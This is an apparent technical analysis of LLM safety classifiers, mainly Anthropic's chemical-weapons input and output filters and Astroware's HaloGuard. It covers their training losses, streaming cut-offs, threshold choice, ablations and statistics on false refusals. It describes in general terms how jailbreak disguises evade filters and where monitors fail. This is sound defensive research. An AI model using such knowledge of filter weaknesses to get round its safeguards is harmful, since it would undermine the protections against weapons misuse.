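BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −log *p*(*t*) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*(*t*)) for a harmless one, so it is small when the score agrees with the label. The next-token term acts as a regulariser. It rewards the model for continuing to predict the text itself, which discourages it from losing its general language ability while it learns to classify. The constant λ sets the weight of this term.

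The training loss sums over every prefix of an answer (the text up to a given token) and gives each prefix the label of the complete answer. This teaches the classifier to predict harm before it appears, but it also means that a harmless opening counts as harmful if the answer later turns dangerous. For example, "First, dissolve the powder in water" could begin a recipe for lemonade or for a dangerous substance. If half of the training answers with that opening are harmful, the loss is lowest when the classifier scores the opening at 0.5, as Cunningham and colleagues point out in a similar example.

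Another option is to mark where the harm begins. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) does this for an output filter that follows *HaloGuard 1.0*, labeling the tokens before that point safe and the later ones unsafe. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe answers in its first set contained any safe text before the harm, because models that give harmful answers tend to start at once. If Anthropic's synthetic answers are similar, few harmless openings carry the wrong label, but the classifier also trains on few examples of an answer that turns harmful halfway.

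Lenin and colleagues also found that their first filter often classified answers based on the question alone. Given a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier could not make this mistake because its input did not include the question.

### Why one high score ends an answer

Suppose Claude is explaining how people make soap, and the output classifier gives the following scores. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity each word counts as one token.

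| Word | Score | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Soap | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| makers | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| dissolve | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| lye | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| in | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| water | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| before | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| mixing | 0.02 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the system stops the answer at "lye". The classifier would have given the text a score of 0.04 two words later, but the user never sees those words. The average score for the sentence is about 0.12, but only the highest score so far affects the outcome, and that score cannot fall as the answer continues.

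Longer answers have more chances of such a spike. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Claude's answers averaged about 607 tokens. If every token in a harmless answer had an independent chance of one in 100,000 of crossing the threshold, the system would cut off about 0.6% of harmless answers of that length. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their preceding text, so their scores are not independent and the risk probably grows more slowly with length.

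Sharma and colleagues built this feature of streaming into the training by replacing the score at each token with the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far. The soap answer is harmless, so each position adds −log(1 − score) to the loss. With the ordinary scores, the total is about 1.5 (using natural logarithms). With the cumulative maximum, the spike counts again at every later position, and the total rises to about 6.1. Training therefore penalizes isolated spikes in harmless text much more heavily.

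The cumulative maximum also changes the best score for an ambiguous opening. Take two answers that share their first *n* tokens and then differ for *m* tokens, one becoming harmful and the other staying harmless. Suppose the classifier gives the opening a constant score *s* and recognises the harmful continuation at once. Leaving out the next-token term, the combined loss is approximately

−*n* log *s* − (*n* + *m*) log(1 − *s*),

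because the harmless answer keeps the score *s* to its end. The loss is lowest at *s* = *n* / (2*n* + *m*). With an opening of 10 tokens and continuations of 80, the best score is 0.1, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary loss. The classifier therefore has a reason to wait for clearer evidence before it raises the score. In their experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the cumulative maximum improved performance.

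The drawback is that at each position the training signal passes only through the highest-scoring token so far. The other tokens get no correction, and early in training the highest score may fall almost anywhere, so learning can become unstable. The researchers therefore changed from one kind of score to the other gradually, using

(1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far.

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Halfway through that rise, the word "in" from the soap answer would count as 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 0.40. In the last quarter, only the cumulative maximum counts.

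*Kelp* (2025), which describes another streaming filter, warns of high false-positive rates when training corrects only the score at the end of an answer and leaves earlier scores unconstrained. Anthropic's loss covers every position, so it avoids this problem, but the decision to block still depends on a single token.

Other developers have changed the stopping rule. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a rule that stops an answer only after a chosen number of harmful tokens. Lenin and colleagues stop an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Either rule could let the soap answer continue, provided the first required two harmful tokens. Waiting may let more harmful text appear, and a rule that needs a long run of high scores can't catch a very short harmful answer, which is why Lenin and colleagues added the higher limit for single tokens.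 Cunningham and colleagues later averaged their probe's scores over neighbouring tokens.

### Which model to start from

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one the classifiers guarded, using the same data and training settings for each. The base version had only learned to predict text. A second version had also been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a third had additional training to be helpful even when that meant being harmful. The base version produced the best input and output classifiers.

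The paper's explanation, that assistant training gives a model its own idea of harm, is less obvious for the helpful-only version, whose training should have weakened that idea. Some of it may have survived if the developers started from the harmless version. Or any assistant training may make a model harder to adapt to a new task. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities, but in either case the practical advice is to start from the base model.

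The researchers also checked whether special training was necessary. They asked the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a filter with instructions alone, with instructions to reason step by step, and with 32 worked examples in the prompt. The trained Haiku classifiers blocked more of the unfamiliar attacks than any of these, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. More examples in the prompt generally helped the larger model but made every check longer.

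### Choosing the thresholds

The system needs a threshold for each classifier and blocks a conversation if either score exceeds its threshold. False refusals from both classifiers therefore count toward the same limit. If the input classifier wrongly blocks 0.3% of conversations and the output classifier wrongly blocks a different 0.2%, the system wrongly blocks 0.5%. A stricter input threshold thus limits how strict the output threshold can be.

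Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that blocked the most test attacks while keeping false positives within three limits. The limits came from two public prompt collections, WildChat and OR-Bench.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected real conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats. The public version has 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages, from April 2023 to May 2024. About 41% have more than one turn, meaning a user message and its reply. At least one of two automatic filters flagged about 10% of user turns as toxic. Nearly nine in ten of the turns flagged by one of these filters were sexual, so a filter for chemical weapons should let almost all of the flagged turns through.

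*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains prompts designed to provoke mistaken refusals. Cui and colleagues explain that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals, because mistaken refusals occur mostly on borderline requests. They had a language model write toxic prompts in ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and rewrite each as five safe prompts that other models might still refuse, like a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was safe. The older Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the resulting 80,000 prompts.

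The three limits were as follows.

| Test set | Limit on false positives |
|---|---|
| WildChat, several turns | At most 0.5 percentage points more than Claude without classifiers |
| WildChat, one turn | At most 5% in total |
| OR-Bench | At most 5 percentage points more than Claude without classifiers |

The limit for OR-Bench is loose because its prompts are unusually hard. Wrongly blocking 5% of ordinary conversations would annoy many people, but the same rate might be tolerable on trick questions. The limit for single-turn WildChat is harder to explain, since those are ordinary conversations too. It covers Claude's own refusals as well as the filter's blocks, which may explain part of the difference.

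An invented example shows how the choice works. The multi-turn and OR-Bench columns give the percentage points the classifiers add, and the single-turn column gives the total rate.

| Input threshold | Output threshold | Attacks blocked | Several turns | One turn | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 98% | 0.7 | 3.4% | 4.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 95% | 0.4 | 2.7% | 3.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 88% | 0.1 | 2.1% | 1.6 |

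The thresholds of 0.40 and 0.45 block the most attacks, but they add 0.7 points on conversations with several turns, which exceeds the limit. The other two pairs satisfy every limit, so the developers would choose 0.60 and 0.55, which block seven points more attacks. The highest thresholds in the table would refuse far fewer harmless users, but the procedure gives no credit for staying far below a limit. How often the system refuses harmless users therefore depends heavily on where the developers set the limits. For several later classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the refusal rate on WildChat was 0.1%.

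Researchers can also use this method to compare classifiers fairly. Suppose one classifier blocks 95% of attacks and 4% of harmless prompts, while another blocks 90% and 1%. It is unclear which is better, because the first may simply have a lower threshold. Researchers therefore set both thresholds so that each classifier blocks the same share of harmless prompts, say 5 out of 1,000. They then measure the share of attacks each one blocks, which is called the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

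By this measure, a classifier that gives harmless text high scores catches fewer attacks. If ten of the 1,000 harmless prompts score above 0.90, the developers have to raise the threshold until only five remain above it, and the filter then misses every attack that scores below the new threshold. If better training lowers the scores of those ten prompts to 0.20, the developers can lower the threshold, and the filter catches more attacks even if its scores for attacks haven't changed.

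The limits depend on how well the test sets represent real use. The average user message in WildChat has about 296 tokens, whereas the average input in the Claude.ai sample had about 19,300. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the second counts everything sent to Claude at once and the two companies' models divide text differently. Even so, thresholds that suit short chats from 2023 may not suit long documents. OR-Bench covers general harms, so it tests whether a chemical-weapons filter has started flagging harm-related prompts in general, but it may contain few questions from working chemists.

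### Ciphers and unintelligible text

The template's rule against ciphers also covers new languages and completely unintelligible text. This blanket rule is simpler to enforce than a narrower one, which would require the input classifier to work out what each code conceals. A small model would often fail at that, and an attacker could always invent a harder code.

Because the rule is simple, it also affects innocent users. For example, it applies to a novelist who teaches Claude an invented language for a fantasy book. A question about how Julius Caesar's cipher worked falls outside the rule's wording because the user isn't teaching Claude to communicate in it, but a classifier may not always distinguish the two cases. Garbled text from a bad scan could trigger the part about unintelligible conversations.

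Raising the threshold is a poor way to fix these refusals. The classifier has learned to give coded messages high scores, so a threshold high enough to let the novelist through would also let through attackers who use the same methods. The developers would have to change the rule, for example by allowing coded messages when the classifier can read the answer together with the request, as it can in the 2026 redesign.

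### Larger models and more data

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same amount of data. At a fixed false-positive rate, the larger ones blocked more attacks. Larger input classifiers also lost less performance on unfamiliar kinds of attack. In separate experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku, more training data substantially improved the classifiers, and using more methods to rewrite the examples generally helped too.

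The test of unfamiliar attacks used 5,681 attempts built with techniques that had not been used to augment the training data. Output classifiers unexpectedly did better on these than on the familiar attacks. The researchers suggest two explanations. The techniques change the user's request, so they are new to the input classifier, but they may leave Claude's answer looking fairly ordinary to the output classifier. The unfamiliar attacks were also more likely to impair Claude's ability to answer sensibly, and odd answers may look more suspicious. If so, the higher score is partly due to weaker attacks.

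Larger classifiers also made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions, but the researchers compared them at a setting that blocked only 20% of attacks, while the complete system blocked 95%. Blocking 95% requires a much lower threshold, so the size of the benefit at that level is uncertain.

A larger classifier also costs more to run, because it processes every conversation. Better training methods can partly make up for a smaller model. When Sharma and colleagues moved from Sonnet to the smaller Haiku and improved the training, the new classifiers were as robust as the prototype and blocked fewer harmless requests.

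### Stopping a harmful answer in time

The main tests graded complete answers. In the separate check on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, harmful text appeared before the system stopped the answer in 117 cases (1.17%), based on grading by a language model. The system never blocked another 330 attempts. Even if all of those had produced harmful answers, harmful text would have appeared in at most 447 attempts by this grading, or about 4.5%.

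The 1.17% figure may make the output classifier look quicker than it is, because the total includes every attempt that the input classifier blocked before Claude wrote anything. If the input classifier had caught 8,000 of the 9,670 blocked attempts, for example, the output classifier would have stopped the other 1,670, and the 117 late stops would be 7% of those. A lower output threshold would stop some of those 117 answers sooner, but it would also cut off more harmless answers partway through.

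## Testing whether the permitted categories help

Sharma and colleagues trained their chemical-weapons classifiers again without the permitted list to measure what the list contributes. This is an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove one part of a system and see how much worse it performs.

### Training without the permitted list

The researchers left out every example generated from the harmless constitution, which removed the harmless text written to cover chosen subjects, such as school chemistry or phishing. They kept the forbidden examples and the benign pool, so the classifiers were still trained on ordinary harmless text.

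Sharma and colleagues report that including the permitted examples "improves robustness by over 40%". Robustness here is the share of attacks a classifier blocks while its false positives stay within fixed limits. The text doesn't give separate figures for the input and output classifiers, or say whether 40% means percentage points or a relative increase. If a classifier trained with the list blocks 90% of attacks, the same classifier without the list would block less than 50% if the gain is in points, or less than about 64% if it is relative.

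No classifier can block more than 100% of attacks, so the version without the list blocked at most 60% on the first reading and at most 71% on the second. Either way, it missed more than a quarter of attacks. The list therefore had a large effect for something two people could probably write in a day.

However, removing the list shrinks the training set as well as changing the subjects it covers, and the same researchers found that classifiers improve substantially with more data. They don't report a comparison in which an equal amount of ordinary text replaced the missing examples, so some of the 40% may be due to the smaller training set.

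Removal also raises the share of harmful examples, but this probably matters less. For an ideal classifier,

log-odds of harm = evidence from the text + log(*h* / (1 − *h*)),

where *h* is the harmful share of the training data. A higher *h* adds the same amount to every text's log-odds. When the developers reset the threshold to meet the same false-positive limit, it rises by that amount too, and the classifier blocks the same texts as before.

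Disguises are another possible cause. If the researchers disguised the synthetic examples but not the benign pool, then once the permitted examples were removed, every disguised text left in the training data was harmful. A fairer control would replace the permitted examples with the same number of ordinary texts, disguised in the same ways.

### How harmless examples help catch attacks

Examples of harmless text lead a filter to block more attacks because they let it use a lower threshold. The false-positive limit is fixed, so the highest-scoring harmless texts determine how low the threshold can go. When the examples bring those scores down, the threshold can drop too, and the filter catches more attacks.

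A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the classifier's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, follow a bell curve for harmless texts and another for attacks. The share of attacks blocked is then

Φ((*A* − *H* − *k* × *s*) / *r*),

where *A* and *H* are the average scores of attacks and harmless texts, *r* and *s* are the spreads (standard deviations) of those scores, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The number *k* depends on the false-positive limit and is about 2.58 for 0.5%. The scores below are invented.

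| | Without permitted examples | With permitted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmless score | −4 | −4 |
| Spread of harmless scores | 2 | 1.2 |
| Average attack score | 2 | 2 |
| Spread of attack scores | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold | 1.15 | −0.91 |
| Attacks blocked | 66% | 93% |

The attacks get exactly the same scores in both columns, and the average score for harmless texts is also the same. Only the spread of the harmless scores has changed, because fewer harmless texts now look suspicious. The developers can therefore lower the threshold so that the filter catches attacks that used to fall just below it.

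The model also suggests why the benign pool is not enough. Most texts in the pool already score low, so adding more of them would hardly affect the highest scores. The highest-scoring texts are likely to share vocabulary or a style with forbidden content, and a permitted list lets the developers generate more texts like these. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues think the permitted examples help the classifier recognise the kind of harmless query they use to set the thresholds.

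Developers can use the improvement to reduce refusals instead of increasing robustness by 40%, but they can't get the full benefit of both. If they kept the old threshold of 1.15 in the example, the filter would still block 66% of attacks, and its false-positive rate would fall from one in 200 to less than one in 100,000. The actual gain would be smaller because real scores have more extreme values than a bell curve.

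### Removing one group at a time

The thresholds depend partly on OR-Bench, whose prompts cover harmful-sounding subjects in general. The permitted examples of hacking, fraud and other non-chemical harms might therefore account for most of any benefit from the permitted categories, since they teach the classifier to give such subjects low scores.

Sharma and colleagues removed each of the three permitted groups in turn and retrained the classifiers. Performance fell every time, most clearly for the output classifier. No single group had the greatest effect on both classifiers. The groups may still differ in importance, since one could matter most for the input classifier and another for the output classifier.

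The result fits the idea that each group corrects a different mistake. But removing any group also reduces the amount of data, and if only the amount mattered, every removal would still hurt and none would stand out. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to replace each removed group with extra examples from the remaining groups.

Sharma and colleagues don't explain why the output classifier depended more on the list. The input classifier may have depended on it less because it gets written instructions with every conversation. Its template includes a statement that the filter is concerned with chemicals "specifically, not other forms of harm" and a warning against excessive zeal. The paper shows no such template for the trained output classifier, only for an untrained model used as a comparison. If the output classifier worked without instructions, it had to learn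 the whole rule from examples. Its scoring may also contribute, since a single high score anywhere in a long answer is enough to stop the answer.

### Refusals, other subjects and longer lists

Both experiments compared classifiers at fixed false-positive limits, so they don't directly measure how many Claude.ai users a classifier without the list would refuse. To estimate that, the researchers would have had to run the retrained versions on real conversations.

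The experiments also covered only chemical weapons. Chemistry suits a permitted list because there are few forbidden substances and many easily named harmless subjects that share their vocabulary. A list of subjects is less useful in computer security, where an attacker and a defender may need the same explanation of a flaw but intend to use it differently.

The results also don't show whether a longer list would help. Going from no list to well over a hundred entries made a large difference, but the next hundred might add little. Sharma and colleagues expect further gains, but they base this only on preliminary experiments. A more direct test would be to train classifiers on a quarter, half and all of the entries, with the same total number of examples each time, and see whether performance still improves between half the list and the full list.

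### HaloGuard's matched pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* tests similar ideas outside Anthropic, on many kinds of harm. Astroware trained two filters, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, on data built from 1,259,451 records. Of these, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to a forbidden category, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless prompts.

Astroware uses two kinds of harmless data to address two kinds of mistake. Near-boundary prompts are meant to correct a filter that may block a fire investigator because the question resembles one an arsonist might ask. Ordinary prompts are meant to correct a filter that may block an everyday request because of an irrelevant feature, such as unusual formatting. Anthropic's benign pool resembles the ordinary prompts, but Anthropic's permitted list mixes subjects close to chemical weapons with subjects far from them.

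The near-boundary data rely on matched pairs. A model writes a harmful request and a harmless twin together, changing the purpose but keeping the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible. For example, a request for help burning down a building might have a twin about how investigators detect accelerants. The twin takes one of nine legitimate angles, including law, history, journalism and clinical work. It also refers to four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or incidents, and includes an instruction not to give operational detail.

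Astroware applies the same role-play, encodings and other disguises to each harmful request and its harmless twin, so the filter can't infer the label from the vocabulary or the disguise. It also keeps each pair, with all its variants and translations, in the same data split. If a harmful request were in the training set and its twin in the test set, the filter could recognise the topic, and the score would be hard to interpret.

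Other developers have adopted similar pairs. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents. The filter's developers had 74 openly available models write risky examples, each paired with a harmless one that shares its surface features. Using many models should make the examples more varied, though some of the models are weaker writers than others.

### Checking the examples

Near-boundary examples are easy to get wrong. The supposedly harmless counterpart of a harmful example may contain usable instructions, and the filter then learns to allow them. It may also be so general that it is no longer near the boundary, and the filter learns little from it.

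Astroware runs several checks for this. One compares each label with the content, and another rejects or rewrites harmless prompts that contain operational help. Others remove refusals and empty or malformed text. A judge model compares records with the written rules and rewrites those that no longer match. A separate search checks whether the statutes and cases in the twins exist, and it found errors in about 3% of citations during development.

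The developers keep the rejected and rewritten records to look for faults in the rules. If records meant for the harmless side of a category repeatedly contain dangerous instructions, they take this as a sign that they wrote the category or its prompt badly. Anthropic could do the same with its own lists, since a category that keeps producing doubtful labels probably needs a clearer definition.

The judge skips encoded prompts because it can't decode them. In a small trial with Amharic, a model meant to verify harmful translations rejected 29 of 30, although manual review and a separate refusal check found them accurate. Astroware then switched that check off for Amharic and some other African languages. The report doesn't give the share of records the checks removed or compare filters trained with and without the checks.

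### HaloGuard's reported results

All the results in *HaloGuard 1.0* come from Astroware's own tests. On seven English benchmarks, the smaller filter wrongly blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The report gives conflicting figures for the larger filter. One table lists 4.7% of harmless prompts wrongly blocked and 7.7% of harmful ones missed, while another lists 3.5% and 9.6%. The extra size mainly helps the filter catch harmful prompts according to the first table, but mainly reduces wrongful blocking according to the second.

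Astroware compares its filters with others by F1, a score that combines precision (the share of blocked prompts that are harmful) and recall (another name for the true-positive rate):

F1 = 2 × correct blocks / (2 × correct blocks + wrong blocks + missed prompts).

The smaller HaloGuard filter averaged an F1 of 90.9, and the best competitor averaged 87.0. A higher F1 doesn't necessarily mean fewer false refusals. On a test of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, a filter that catches 450 harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 50 harmless ones has an F1 of 90.0, while one that catches 410 and wrongly blocks 10 has an F1 of 89.1. The report gives no false-positive rates for the competitors, so it doesn't establish that near-boundary data made HaloGuard less prone to false refusals than they are.

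The largest gains over competitors came on the benchmarks ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. Astroware credits its boundary-focused data, but it also modeled the style of its prompts on the training portions of both benchmarks. Familiarity with that style may explain some of the advantage, although some competitors were probably familiar with it too.

Astroware also reviewed 1,420 of its filter's apparent errors against its own rules. It concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false positives. One of the mislabelled misses was a prompt asking for a "plan for world domination", which the benchmark labelled "harmful". Correcting the labels lowered the smaller filter's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The report calls such corrected figures conservative, but the correction favours the filter, because Astroware reviewed only cases where the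 filter and the benchmark disagreed and so could not find errors they shared.

No experiment in the report retrains the filter without the near-boundary prompts. The closest thing to an ablation is an unplanned comparison from an early design, in which Astroware translated only the harmful prompts. The filter then rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Translating harmless prompts as well reduced the problem. This supports balancing formats between harmful and harmless prompts, but the report gives no error rates from before the change.

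The problem also persists in some languages. The table below sets the make-up of the training data beside the smaller filter's false-positive rate.

| Language group | Near-boundary harmless | Ordinary harmless | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.7% | 7.9% | 22.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 53.7% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
| Indic | 55.4% | 15.9% | 68.5% |
| Arabic-script | 50.5% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
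| European/Semitic | 44.6% | 28.7% | 16.2% |
| Southeast Asian | 49.0% | 20.9% | 62.7% |

The Indic languages have the largest share of near-boundary harmless prompts and the highest false-positive rate, so a large share of such prompts does not guarantee few false refusals. Astroware attributes the result to thin coverage of harmful prompts in these languages and recommends more and cleaner near-boundary data for them. Translation quality may also contribute, because Astroware checked the intent of most harmful translations but not of harmless ones. The false-positive rate also depends heavily on the test. For English, it is 22.1% here, five times the rate on the seven benchmarks.

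### Does label quality explain the difference?

Sharma and colleagues dropped their near-boundary questions as noise, while nearly half of HaloGuard's records are near-boundary. Astroware may have been able to use such records because its labels were more reliable.

*BARRED* (2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. It describes a method for generating examples near the boundary of a written policy, in which several models debate whether each label is correct. Small models trained on these examples matched or beat much larger ones on four tasks, which included regulatory compliance but nothing about weapons. Removing the debate made the training data worse, and so did removing a step that spreads the examples across the subject, so correct labels were only part of what made the data useful.

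A debate can correct a model that misapplies a clear rule, but it helps less when the rule gives no clear answer, which may have been Anthropic's problem. HaloGuard's rules explicitly allow historical analysis of chemical weapons if it contains no operational detail, while Anthropic's two lists don't make clear how to label a short history of sarin.

The filters also take different inputs. HaloGuard gets only the user's request, which often reveals the purpose, while Anthropic's output classifier gets only the answer. A fire investigator and an arsonist may ask different questions and get much the same paragraph about accelerants. Even if both requests are labelled perfectly, the nearly identical answers can have opposite labels, which are noise for this kind of output classifier.

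The data that improved Anthropic's prototype, which had a much shorter permitted list, included questions of the kind that the researchers later dropped. Perhaps those questions helped while the classifiers had few other harmless examples on related subjects, but did more harm than good once the longer list supplied cleaner ones.

Label quality plausibly explains part of the result, but the unclear rule and the missing context seem at least as important. Anthropic could test this with the questions it dropped. It would first have to write down how much history and general chemistry to allow, then relabel the questions under that rule and retrain both classifiers. If the input classifier improved and the output classifier did not, the missing context would be the more likely cause.

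## Measuring refusals of ordinary users

Sharma and colleagues used Claude.ai traffic to estimate how many more people are refused an answer when Anthropic turns the classifiers on. They report three easily confused figures, each for a different system.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic. A later system, which guarded against the same range of weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. A third system, which guarded only against chemical weapons, raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

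The last figure, 0.38, is an increase, while the other two are shares of all traffic. For instance, if Claude alone refused 1% of conversations, Claude with the chemical-weapons classifiers would refuse 1.38%, not far below 1.74%. It is also unclear whether the 1.74% includes Claude's own refusals. Dividing 1.74 by 0.38 therefore doesn't show how much better the third system is.

United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* mixes the two kinds of figure when it describes the 2026 redesign's 0.05% refusal rate as "down from 0.38%". Anthropic has also described the 0.38% as an increase on harmless queries, although the sample was random traffic and the researchers don't report removing harmful conversations from it. This hardly matters in practice, because harmful conversations are likely to be rare in such a sample. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful,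 a sample of 5,000 contains an average of 0.5 harmful conversations, so nearly all the extra refusals were probably mistakes.

### What changed between the three systems

| | Prototype | Improved CBRN system | Chemical-weapons system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% | About 1.74% | 0.38 points more than Claude alone |
| Forbidden content | CBRN weapons | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
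| Permitted list | Short, or not a separate list | Presumably expanded | Well over a hundred entries |
| Thresholds | Set to favour blocking attacks | Reset | Reset |
| Classifiers trained from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku without assistant training |
| Machine-written attacks in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |

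After the prototype, the researchers also used more training data, added ways of rewriting the examples and chose better training settings. They don't report refusals on Claude.ai after each change, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 44% to 1.74% came from the permitted list.

The thresholds alone could have had a very large effect on refusals. If the scores of harmless conversations follow a bell curve, a filter that refuses 44% of them has its threshold 0.15 standard deviations above the average score, while one that refuses 1.74% has its threshold 2.11 standard deviations above the average. The developers could quickly raise the threshold by that much without changing the classifier or its training data, but the filter would then miss more attacks.

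The improved CBRN system doesn't seem to have reduced refusals just by raising the threshold for blocking. When Sharma and colleagues ran it on a sample of prompts from the prototype's testers, fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, though in an appendix they describe the two systems as equally robust. Either way, the improved classifiers were better at telling harmful text from harmless text, which a higher threshold can't achieve. The comparison somewhat favours the newer system, because the testers had written their prompts to exploit the prototype's weaknesses and never attacked the newer one.

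The descriptions of the permitted list also differ. In the main text, the researchers write that they "substantially expanded" the harmless constitution. In Appendix D.2, which compares the chemical-weapons system with the prototype, they list "explicitly including a harmless constitution" among the improvements, which suggests the prototype had none. The prototype's training data did contain synthetic harmless examples, so a model must have had some harmless subjects to write about. Perhaps those subjects were in the same document as the forbidden ones, and the researchers later moved them to a separate list. If so, both descriptions are right, but the size of the expansion remains unknown.

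The third system differs from the second mainly in scope, since it covers only chemical weapons rather than all CBRN weapons. It can therefore ignore most of the questions about viruses, toxins and reactors that a broader filter might need to flag. This narrower scope would probably reduce refusals even if the method had not improved.

### Whether the rise could be chance

The 0.38-percentage-point rise equals 19 extra refusals in 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations by Free and Pro users. In its announcement, Anthropic called the rise not statistically significant, meaning a difference this large could plausibly arise by chance even if the classifiers had no effect.

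The usual test treats the refusal rates with and without classifiers as if they came from two separate samples. If *p* is the rate without classifiers, *q* the rate with them and *n* the number of conversations in each sample, the standard error of the difference is

√((*p* × (1 − *p*) + *q* × (1 − *q*)) / *n*).

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured difference. If the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

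The result depends on how often Claude refuses without the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues plot this rate on a chart with a scale from 0 to 3% but don't give the exact figure, so the table shows the result for several possible rates.

| Refusals without classifiers | Refusals with classifiers | 95% interval for the rise, in points | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.88% | 0.06 to 0.70 | Yes |
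| 1.0% | 1.38% | −0.05 to 0.81 | No |
| 1.5% | 1.88% | −0.13 to 0.89 | No |
| 2.0% | 2.38% | −0.19 to 0.95 | No |

Under this test, the rise stops being significant once the starting rate exceeds about 0.76%. If Anthropic used this test, Claude's refusal rate without the classifiers must have been higher than that. Anthropic calculated an error bar for each rate, so it may instead have checked whether the two error bars overlapped. By that stricter standard, the rise would not be significant at any starting rate above about 0.3%.

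Either way, the result is weak evidence about whether the classifiers refuse more people, because the sample is too small. From a starting rate of 1%, an increase would have to reach about 0.43 percentage points to be statistically significant in this test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of 0.38 percentage points, the researchers would need about 12,800 conversations in each sample.

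### Comparing the same conversations

The test above also ignores useful information if both systems saw the same conversations. Most of the uncertainty in the table comes from Claude's own refusals, which could by chance be more common in one sample than in the other. With a single set of conversations, Claude's refusals are the same for both systems and cancel out, so the difference in refusals is the number of conversations that Claude answered and the classifiers blocked.

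If that number was 19, and the blocks were rare, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for the expected count runs from about 11.4 to 29.7. Dividing these bounds by 5,000 gives a rise of between 0.23 and 0.59 percentage points. The rise cannot be zero, because even one such block shows that the classifiers refuse something Claude would have answered.

Anthropic doesn't report this interval, which is calculated from the published figures. The calculation assumes that the researchers scored both systems on the same conversations and that the classifiers can only add refusals. The first assumption is likely true, since the paper mentions only one sample of 5,000. The second holds if the researchers kept Claude's answers fixed and ran the classifiers over them, as they did in a separate test on chemistry questions.

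If Claude wrote new answers for the second measurement, some of its refusals would have changed by chance. The net rise of 19 might then consist of 30 new refusals and 11 that disappeared. With those numbers, the interval would widen to roughly 0.13 to 0.63 points and would still exclude zero. The classifiers therefore very probably cause extra refusals, a few in every thousand conversations. The narrower interval amounts to between 2,300 and 5,900 extra refusals per million conversations.

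The live rate might differ from the measured one for two reasons. First, Sharma and colleagues ran most of their automated tests on complete answers. If they counted a block only when the score at the end of an answer was too high, they missed answers that a streaming filter would have cut off at an earlier spike, such as the one caused by the sentence about soap and lye. Second, the sample covered only Free and Pro users of Claude.ai. Companies that build on Claude directly, such as a supplier of laboratory software, may send far more requests about chemistry.

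### Refusals of chemistry questions

An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide large differences between users. A chemical-weapons filter is more likely to refuse a chemist than someone asking for a workout plan, because chemists use many of the same words as the requests it is meant to block. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with two sets of exam questions and one set of real chats.

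The exam questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and from the graduate-level GPQA. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of those in GPQA. The advantage of exam questions over live traffic is that they are known to be harmless, so every flag is a mistake.

The refusal rates for the two sets differ by a factor of about seventeen. An advanced question may list several reagents and reaction conditions and ask for the product, which looks much like a step in a synthesis. The classifier would have to solve at least part of the problem to recognize that the product is harmless, and a small model often can't. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) also reports refusals of medical exam questions put to a later Claude model, though the cause there is uncertain.

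Few people send Claude GPQA questions, so the researchers also looked for chemistry in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether each conversation contained a request for chemistry information. They told it to include questions about topics such as reactions, storage, safety, pollution and biochemistry, and to exclude ordinary cooking. They kept the conversations for which the model was at least 99% confident, then sampled 500 single-turn and 500 multi-turn conversations.

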